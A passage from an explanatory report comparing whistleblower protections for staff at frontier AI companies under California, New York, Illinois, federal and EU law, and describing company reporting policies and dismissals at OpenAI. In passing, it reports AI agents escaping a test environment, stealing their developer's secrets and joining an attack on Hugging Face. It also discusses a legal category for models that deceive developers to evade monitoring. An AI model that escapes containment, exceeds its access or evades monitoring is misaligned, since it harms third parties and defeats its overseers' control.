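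The proposals that Constantin describes concern companies' duties and would not change the whistleblower clauses, but they could still help employees. If the law required developers to monitor models in training, any employee in California, whatever their job, could report a failure to do so under section 1102.5. The agents' breakout in May would have been a good candidate. But OpenAI's definition is narrow and would not obviously cover an agent that stole secrets from its own developer, as OpenAI's agents did.

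In November, a large Carnegie Endowment study, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about incident reporting. Scott Singer was the lead writer, and Marta Ziosi was among the 13 authors. The study describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose what they find, and the government checks. It argues that California still needs to make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and to build its capacity to evaluate models. Two members of the group have since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services and to Anthropic, so the group is well informed but not entirely detached from the law.

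The legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 in 2026. Newsom had until 30 September to sign that year's bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses 2026), a forum post from mid-November, lists two new laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to be audited. It also describes an executive order of 18 September in which Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations, due by 16 November, on mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside companies, emergency shutdowns and broader incident reporting.

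Moses considers the existing whistleblower protections "relatively good" and gives changes to them a low priority. That is reasonable for the risk assessor but much less so for the contractor. Any improvement may also be slow, because California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in 2028 unless two thirds of the legislature agreed to treat it as urgent.

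### New York's general whistleblower law

New York's AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general employment law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature then replaced its text with a version closer to SB 53. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has ten sections, including ones on transparency, reporting and violations, but no section heading mentions whistleblowers.

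New York's general law makes this omission less important, because it is in some ways better than SB 53. An earlier version protected employees only if there had been an actual violation that also created a substantial and specific danger. According to the Central New York Business Journal, the law now protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or that such a danger exists. It also covers independent contractors, according to State Senator Jessica Ramos, the bill's sponsor, quoted in Vote Smart's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees from Retaliation*.

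LawAI notes that New York's law can cover significant harm to even one person. In the nerve agent example, the risk assessor, the engineer and the contractor could therefore all report the danger, whether or not the release broke the company's framework. They could report it even if the model seemed likely to kill ten people rather than fifty-one.

New York's definition of danger is better for employees, but few insiders can use it, since most frontier developers have their headquarters in California and most of their staff work under California law. The New York statute was also written for every industry, so it does not require AI companies to provide an anonymous channel, update the person who reported, or inform the board, as California's law does.

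The RAISE Act also gives New York employees more violations to report. Once it takes effect, a developer that breaks the act's disclosure rules will be violating state law, and an employee will be able to report this without proving that anyone is in danger. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

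### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the act creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the act's requirements for internal whistleblower reporting go further than California's and New York's.

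The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But Illinois's general whistleblower statute, which LawAI notes applies in every industry, also covers smaller dangers that break no law. An Illinois engineer who thinks a model could kill 20 people can therefore rely on that statute, while a California engineer with the same concern may have no legal protection.

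| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower clauses in the AI law | Yes, mainly for staff who deal with critical safety risks | No | Yes |
| General state law covers a public danger that breaks no law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Mandatory independent audits | No | No | From 2028 |
| AI law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

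The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York deadline. California's 15-day deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Incident reports, risk summaries and audits

These laws also let officials learn about danger without a whistleblower. In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public may report them too. Illinois developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

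California defines most incidents by their consequences, so incident reports mostly arrive after the harm. One exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Such a report could be a valuable early warning, but the company first decides whether the model's behaviour meets the definition. An employee who disagrees could report the company for failing to file.

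Ganz and Koch argue that SB 53 puts the heaviest responsibility on the wrong people. A developer that discovers a specific catastrophic danger does not have to report it until harm occurs, so warning the state is left to an employee who may lose her career. LawAI makes the same criticism. If the company had to report such dangers, the employee would only have to point out a missing report.

California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models the public has never seen. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Illinois has a similar requirement. These summaries partly address the fear that companies will build dangerous systems entirely in secret. However, the developer writes them, and an official who reads only a summary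 may not know what is missing. A covered employee could tell the attorney general what was left out, and the attorney general can share the report with other state agencies.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, which would give officials a source of information besides employees. But the requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. That offers little reassurance to anyone who expects the decisive systems to arrive in 2027. Audits also happen at intervals, and an employee might notice a problem between them. Audits and employee reports work best together, because auditors can demand records that an employee would be afraid to copy, and employees can tell auditors which records to ask for.

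### The threat from federal law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. In it, he also threatened to withhold high-speed internet funding from states that do not comply, the San Francisco Public Press reports. Moses writes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, though SB 53 was still in force in mid-November 2026.

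The order did not repeal any state law, and the government would have to win in court to get one struck down. A federal statute would be a greater threat to these laws. Ganz and Koch warn that a moratorium on state AI laws would remove the companies' duty to assess their own risks and employees' ability to speak up about them.

A moratorium limited to AI laws might leave California's section 1102.5 and the general statutes in New York and Illinois untouched, because they apply to every industry. But section 1102.5 would become much less useful to AI staff, because it protects reports of violations, and without SB 53 there would again be few AI safety rules to violate. New York's law would lose less of its usefulness, since employees could still report a serious danger even if every AI regulation disappeared.

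Federal contracts could also limit SB 53 without any new federal law, because the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. If a defence contract forbade staff to discuss a project with anyone outside the federal government, an employee might lose the right to warn California's attorney general about it. She could presumably still report to a federal authority, but that might mean warning the government that had commissioned the work.

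## Bills in Congress and the European Union's rules

A federal law could protect AI employees in every state. The main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Congress has not passed it. Since August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act, but this protection does little for staff in California.

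### What S. 1792 would protect

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would forbid retaliation against someone for reporting any of the following:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
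- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means

The employee needs only a reasonable belief that what she reports fits one of these descriptions.

The security clause looks the easiest to use, because it does not require a theft. William Saunders's claim that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have taken GPT-4 would have qualified while GPT-4 was among the best models. The same claim about a much older model might not qualify, because the technology must match or exceed the state of the art at the time of the lapse.

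The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a hospital worker could use it to report a dangerous diagnostic system.

Under the bill, whistleblowers could report to the US Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. The bill does not protect reports to the press, and it is unclear whether a state attorney general's office counts as a law enforcement agency. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose amending the bill to list state officials explicitly. They also propose covering violations of state AI laws, because the states have moved faster than Congress.

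### The danger test

The law protecting federal whistleblowers has used a "substantial and specific danger" test for decades, so courts have already worked out much of its meaning. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), an appeals court set out the main factors, which are how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen, and how serious it would be. The case arose after the government dismissed the chief of the US Park Police, who had told a newspaper that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe.

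Bullock and Arnold think the bill probably would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. A researcher who reported that AI might escape human control by 2030 would have a much weaker case than a tester who reported that a model due for release on Friday gives working instructions for a nerve agent. On that reading, the bill excludes much of what worries people who expect advanced AI soon, unless they can connect the worry to a specific failure in a specific system.

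S. 1792 also requires that the company have failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, a condition that federal employees do not face. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase because no federal whistleblower law has used it before and the bill does not define it. An employer could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection.

The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, which helps her a little. But the wording could penalise the earliest warnings, because if she calls a regulator on the day she discovers the danger, the company has not yet had a chance to respond and so may not have failed to do anything.

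### What a dismissed employee could claim

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal district court and ask for a jury.

The bill uses the same procedure as the whistleblower law for airline workers, which divides the burden of proof between employee and company much as SB 53 does.

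S. 1792 may give employees only 90 days to file the initial complaint with the Department of Labor. The bill sets no deadline for that complaint, and the airline law whose procedure it borrows allows 90 days. Gitau and colleagues give the bill's time limit as six years, or three years from discovering the relevant facts if that is later, but this limit applies to the lawsuit, which an employee can bring only after filing the complaint. An employee who relied on the six years could miss the earlier deadline.

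If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The back pay alone would come to $1.2 million before interest if she earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for two years.

Under the bill, no contract could waive an employee's rights or force her into arbitration before she sought relief. A former employee could therefore tell a senator about a dangerous model even if an exit agreement forbade it. But the bill might not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024. It forbids punishment for making a report or assisting an investigation, and he had done neither when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

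### The defence-bill amendment

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress treats as essential and passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues therefore considered the amendment the protections' best chance of reaching a vote.

They also say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. The most important change was probably which bill the amendment was attached to.

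### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued, "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines." The draft combined federal safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

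Its whistleblower section would have given employees and contractors much the same remedies as S. 1792, including double back pay, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. But it would have protected only reports of violations of federal AI law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls this a serious defect. State law already protects such reports in California, where most of the relevant employees live, so the section would have added little. Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix this in a later draft.

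That office claimed in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would raise leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard. The draft did not do this for California's law, which protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) adds that California and Illinois require developers to tell staff about their rights and provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, neither of which the draft required.

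The draft could have left some Californians worse off. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the ban on state laws to affect SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois most. If a court had ruled that the ban voided SB 53's whistleblower clauses along with the rest of the act, risk assessors would have lost their right to report catastrophic dangers that break no law, without gaining a federal right to do so.

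On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists four more sponsors from both parties. The new bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it had no whistleblower section.

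Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post from the Canary Institute, points out that the bill does create a confidential system for reporting safety incidents, which any member of the public, including employees, may use. But the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee for using it.

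The reason for the omission is not public. Obernolte is unlikely to object to protecting whistleblowers in principle, since he introduced the House version of S. 1792 with the Democrat Ted Lieu.

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What whistleblowers could report with protection | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Violations of federal law, dangers and security lapses | In a Senate committee since May 2025 |
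| Defence-bill amendment | Nearly the same as S. 1792 | Proposed in June 2026; the defence bill was still unfinished in October |
| Great American AI Act | Violations of federal AI law | A discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing | In House committees |

Legisletter's tracking page for S. 1792 shows that only one of the 23 members of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee had cosponsored the bill. In mid-October 2026, the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass it. LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

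The defence amendment could advance soonest. In October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add AI provisions to the defence bill, which usually reaches the president in December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

### Arguments for and against S. 1792

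Supporters mainly argue that the government cannot manage dangers it does not know about. Coons said in his office's announcement of the bill, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), that technology companies know far more about their products' risks than regulators, independent researchers or the public. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support the bill. They pointed out that past warnings from technology workers had often concerned conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal.

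Another argument is that the bill would burden companies very little. Bullock and Arnold note that it imposes no safety procedures and delays no products. A company can comply just by not punishing people who make lawful reports.

Supporters also cite the success of whistleblowers elsewhere. Luskin reports that their tips led to about 70% of the money the federal government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. But those whistleblowers could usually claim a share of the money, while S. 1792 would make speaking up less risky but offer no financial reward.

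Critics worry that a disgruntled engineer could steal trade secrets and claim to be reporting a safety problem. The bill limits this risk by protecting only reports made to officials or within the company, so it would not protect an engineer who took designs to a competitor. An official could still leak trade secrets, though, and a company may not trust all 535 members of Congress to keep them confidential.

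The danger test can be criticized as vague, because neither the company nor the employee can know in advance which reports a judge will consider substantial and specific. This uncertainty is a much bigger problem for the employee, who has to decide whether to risk her job. The company can avoid liability by not retaliating, whether or not her report qualifies.

National security can be a reason both for and against protecting whistleblowers. A report that model weights are poorly secured could stop a foreign government from stealing them, but a report about a secret defence project could expose the project. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act", so it would not protect an employee who gave classified information to someone not authorised to receive it. An employee on such a project may therefore need legal advice about whom she can tell, which takes time to get.

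A broader criticism is that Congress is asking employees to do regulators' work. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to empower whistleblowers "rather than regulating the technology itself". Many of the bill's supporters share part of this concern. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition backed S. 1792 but rejected any deal that would pass it in exchange for a ban on state AI laws. The coalition argued that without those laws, whistleblowers could not trust officials to act on their reports.

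### Three gaps and their repairs

Sayidali and colleagues think the bills get most things right but identify three gaps. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch also worked on the amendments that Gitau led, which contain draft wording to close those gaps.

The bills' first gap is that they help only after someone has spoken. S. 1792 would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a protected report, but companies could keep asking staff to sign agreements that appear to forbid one, and an employee who doesn't know the law may think the agreement binds her. The proposed fix, modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, would make it illegal to impose such an agreement. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal year 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty.

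The second gap concerns people the AI company does not pay. A researcher at an outside testing organisation may discover that a developer has hidden bad results. S. 1792 would protect her from her own employer, but not from the developer, which could cut off her access to the model. The fix would cover anyone who has access to a company's non-public system under a written agreement with that company. It might still leave out academics who test public models without an invitation.

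The third is equity. The bill requires double "back pay", but courts disagree about whether that includes shares an employee has not yet earned. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, 44% to 57% of it in equity.

Suppose half of an engineer's pay is equity and she is out of work for two years. She loses 2 × $557,000 = $1,114,000. If a court counts only her cash salary of $278,500, double back pay gives her

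2 × 2 × $278,500 = $1,114,000.

That covers her loss exactly but adds nothing to deter the company. If her shares would have tripled in value in the meantime, her loss would be about $2.2 million and the award would cover only half of it. Gitau and colleagues refer to a remedy that covers 20% to 30% of the real harm, which would require even faster growth or the loss of a larger holding. They propose writing equity into the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would also list clawing back equity as a form of retaliation.

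The July amendments go further than these three repairs. They include:

- a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation
- fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, which is $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion
- prison sentences for managers who knowingly retaliate
- permission for a foreign employee to stay and work in the United States for up to two years, and longer while her complaint is pending, if her employer retaliates by withdrawing support for her visa

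The visa proposal matters because double back pay several years later would not make up for having to leave the country.

Luskin also suggests protecting employees who report that a company has broken its own safety rules. SB 53 already does this in effect for large developers in California by requiring them to follow their published frameworks.

### A hard case: the leaking test environment

Suppose an OpenAI employee in San Francisco learns in early June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that agents have escaped a test environment and reached the internet. She thinks agents in the company's hacking tests could do the same and break into another company. She tells a government body, and OpenAI fires her.

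S. 1792 and SB 53 would ask different questions about her report:

| Question | S. 1792 | SB 53's protection for reports of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Does her job matter? | No | Yes, she must work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| How serious must the danger be? | "Substantial and specific" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Must the company have failed to respond? | Yes | No |

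She has good evidence of a specific danger under the federal test. She can name the flaw, agents have already exploited one such flaw, and the next tests are only weeks away. Her case that the danger is substantial is more debatable. A lawyer for OpenAI would say that a break-in at another technology company is not a threat to public safety. Her lawyer would answer that agents able to break into one company could also break into a hospital.

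She would then have to show that she reasonably thought OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately. That would be difficult if she reported the problem within hours, but much easier after 27 June, when staff let a test run continue despite an alert.

SB 53 covers the kind of incident she fears, but only above a certain scale, and the real attack fell far below that threshold. Her case would depend instead on what she had reasonable cause to believe beforehand. If she expected the agents only to steal some data from another company, she would not meet the threshold.

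If she fears a limited break-in and her managers have ignored her for a month, S. 1792 would therefore probably protect her, but SB 53's danger clause would not. If she has good evidence that the agents could shut down a power grid and calls the attorney general that same afternoon, SB 53 would protect her, provided her job qualifies, but S. 1792 might not. Sayidali and colleagues are right that the federal standard is considerably broader in the size of danger it covers. Deleting its words about an appropriate response would make it protect prompt reports at least as well as SB 53 does.

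Whether a report is protected can also depend on which government body receives it. The federal experts on testing AI models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is part of a non-regulatory agency, so it may not count as a "regulatory or law enforcement agency" under S. 1792, though it might well be "a federal authority" under SB 53. The federal bill would protect a report to a member of Congress, but it is doubtful that California's law does.

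The FRONTIER Act might have helped her more than either danger test. It would require developers to report a loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if it caused no harm. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* interprets this to include any escape from a test environment, though its author is not a lawyer and wants the bill to define the term. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the breakout of 26 May by about 29 May. If it had not, she could have reported a violation of federal law, and California's general whistleblower statute would have protected her regardless of how dangerous the agents were.

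### How the European Union protects reports

The EU's AI Act relies on the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive instead of creating a separate whistleblower system. Under Article 87 of the act, the directive has applied to reports of infringements of the act since 2 August 2026. A directive requires each member state to pass its own law, so the details of an employee's protection depend on the country.

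The directive protects reports of breaches, including reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. It does not generally cover dangers that break no law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so ignoring a serious danger can itself be a breach. An employee in Paris can therefore report that the company has not done a proper risk assessment, and may not have to argue about the number of deaths.

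That approach works less well for systems a company has not released, because the AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A European employee who had warned about the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack would have had to argue that the tests also breached a duty connected with a model already on the market. The protection also would not have covered her yet, because it began three weeks after the attack.

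In 2026 the EU negotiated a delay to the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's proposal did not change Article 87. But employees cannot report a breach of rules that do not yet apply, so the delay also postpones protection for such reports.

The directive covers many more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, the staff of subcontractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former staff and colleagues who help with a report. If a company punishes someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. Contracts cannot waive these rights, and a person is not liable for breaking a confidentiality duty if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

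An employee may report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months.

### The AI Office's tool and public warnings

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can anonymously submit reports in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office. Gitau and colleagues describe the tool as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. Two of them, Koch and Ganz, advised the office on it. For the tool's first eight months, the AI Act did not yet give legal protection to people who used it to report breaches of the act.

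The directive also protects some disclosures to the press and the public, which neither S. 1792 nor SB 53 does. An employee may go public in any of these situations:

- She has reported to the authorities, and they have not taken appropriate action in time.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
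- She reasonably believes that the authorities would probably not deal with the breach, or that reporting to them would expose her to retaliation, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

This is close to the fourth principle of the 2024 right-to-warn letter, with two differences. The directive requires the employee to be reporting a breach of law, and it sets a deadline after which she can treat the official route as having failed. Authorities normally have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Someone who had reported the agents' breakout on 26 May would have had to wait until late August for the three months to pass, six weeks after the attack. In a fast-moving case, the exception for imminent danger would matter much more than the deadline.

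Gitau and colleagues propose very similar conditions for S. 1792 but would exclude classified information. They admit that protecting employees who go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

### Whether staff in the United States benefit

An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, and her information may be useful because the AI Act applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe. But she would probably get little protection, because her contract and employer are American and a California court is unlikely to order the company to reinstate her under French or Irish law.

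California's general whistleblower statute does not cover violations of foreign laws such as the European Union's AI Act. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act applies to reports to American officials, so it may not cover a report to European Union officials. An employee would do better to find an American law that the same conduct breaks and report the conduct to an American agency first.

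Her colleagues in Dublin, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, are much better protected. If they learn about a breach through their work, they can report it to the AI Office even if it happened in California, so the protection Europe adds depends partly on how much the companies tell their European staff. Google DeepMind's staff in London cannot rely on the directive in the same way, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

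## Company reporting channels and the dismissals at OpenAI

If no law protects an employee's warning, the employee has to rely on the company's own promises. OpenAI has published its full whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic has published part of its own. Google DeepMind had not published one for its AI staff by early 2026. Since 2024, OpenAI has dismissed several people who had raised safety concerns or worked with outside safety groups, and their cases give some idea of how well such promises protect employees.

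### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI (2026) issued the current version of its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Only an appendix for the European Union mentions former employees.

Staff can report two kinds of problem. "Misconduct" means breaking a law or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An "AI safety concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The examples include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, gaps in testing, and new risks from a model's capabilities. The second category is much broader than the dangers SB 53 covers.

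An employee can take either kind of problem to the Compliance team, or report it anonymously through the Integrity Line. OpenAI states that it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous caller. What happens next depends on the category:

- For misconduct, an investigation team gathers documents and interviews people. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days.
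- For an AI safety concern, Compliance consults experts and checks whether "the right decision makers" are deciding on the basis of enough information. It may leave the matter there, or pass it to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

So a tester who reports that one week is too short to test a model may learn only that the proper managers have already considered the question. This is defensible, because many safety disputes are disagreements about judgement that no investigator can settle. But the process does little to help someone who thinks those managers are the problem.

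Staff may also report to any outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The policy lists regulators, law enforcement, Congress and any government body authorised to receive reports, and it links to the California attorney general's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". OpenAI promises more here than SB 53 requires. That law probably doesn't cover the job of the engineer in the nerve agent example, but he would at least have OpenAI's promise not to punish him.

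Outside the EU, the policy gives no right to warn the public. It classifies "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. In a summary on its website, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets except in a legally protected disclosure, and the company cites national security as a reason.

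### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for staff: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most capable models. Under the version of the policy adopted in October 2024, anonymous reports went to a designated officer, and complaints about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised in that version that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, which is close to the first right-to-warn principle.

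Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on risk reports and external review. An employee who thought the August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up research, as METR later concluded it did, could therefore probably have used the anonymous channel.

In December 2025 Anthropic published its rules for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic considers these internal reports legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI could not tell on what basis. AIWI was also unsure how far the rules covered research partners and contractors, and how they fitted with Anthropic's policies on other kinds of wrongdoing.

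Google DeepMind relies on its parent company. It referred to Google's public code of conduct and to internal policies when it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). A separate comparison by the institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025). Google's code of conduct covers all of its staff and was not designed for a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but legal.

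### The campaign to publish and AIWI's rating

In July 2025, at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill, AIWI launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets a minimum standard of publishing the complete policy, including who is protected, what they can report, how the company investigates, and what options they have outside the company. More than 35 signatories joined the campaign, including former AI company employees and legal experts.

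OpenAI had published a three-page policy in October 2024, before the campaign began. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the 13-page replacement the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. By AIWI's preliminary count, the new policy fully or partly addresses 8 of 13 recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. AIWI had discussed its findings with OpenAI's leaders, though OpenAI told AIWI the revision was already under way. At that point, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their policies.

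AIWI also found gaps in the policy. It does not commit OpenAI to several things SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to officers and directors, though OpenAI may do them anyway. The policy offers no appeal to someone who disagrees with the outcome, and it is unclear how independent Compliance is of the company's lawyers and executives. However, any employee may use the anonymous channel, which is more than SB 53 requires.

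The most serious weakness, at every company, is that an employee usually can't enforce an internal promise not to retaliate, because most American employment is at will. If OpenAI fired the engineer for calling the attorney general about a danger that broke no law, he might have a good argument that the company had broken its policy and still have no legal case.

AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, and cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure doesn't by itself show that internal reporting is riskier. If about 90% of all whistleblowers begin by telling their employer, they would make up about 90% of retaliation cases even if their risk was no higher than anyone else's. AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer first is sound whether or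 not internal reporting increases the risk.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company.

The two-page accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models, none of which is a protection for employees who speak up. It says each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

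The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in the outside assessments and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but her question is fair when an evaluator's access depends on the company.

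On 12 September, Sam Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Less than three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed an evaluator's main technical contact.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

The dispute over what safety staff may share with outsiders predates the accord. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until April 2024. Most of what the public knows about his dismissal comes from a podcast interview he gave that June, which thezvi summarises.

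Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by China. He says he sent the memo to the board after a major security incident, and that human resources then gave him an official warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI later dismissed him, giving a leak as the main reason. About six months earlier, he had shared a document of safety ideas with outside researchers. He says he had removed the confidential details, and that the only passage OpenAI objected to was a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which was already public. OpenAI also told him he had been unforthcoming during its investigation, and complained about his conversations with people outside the company. He says several dozen former colleagues confirmed that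 such contacts were normal.

Neither side disputes that Aschenbrenner sent the memo and shared the document, but they disagree about why he lost his job. He says the company told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's recollection is accurate, OpenAI admitted that the memo contributed to its decision to fire him. But he might still have had no legal claim under California's general whistleblower statute, because weak security is not necessarily illegal. S. 1792 would have suited his case much better because it has a clause on security vulnerabilities.

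### The executive dismissed in January 2026

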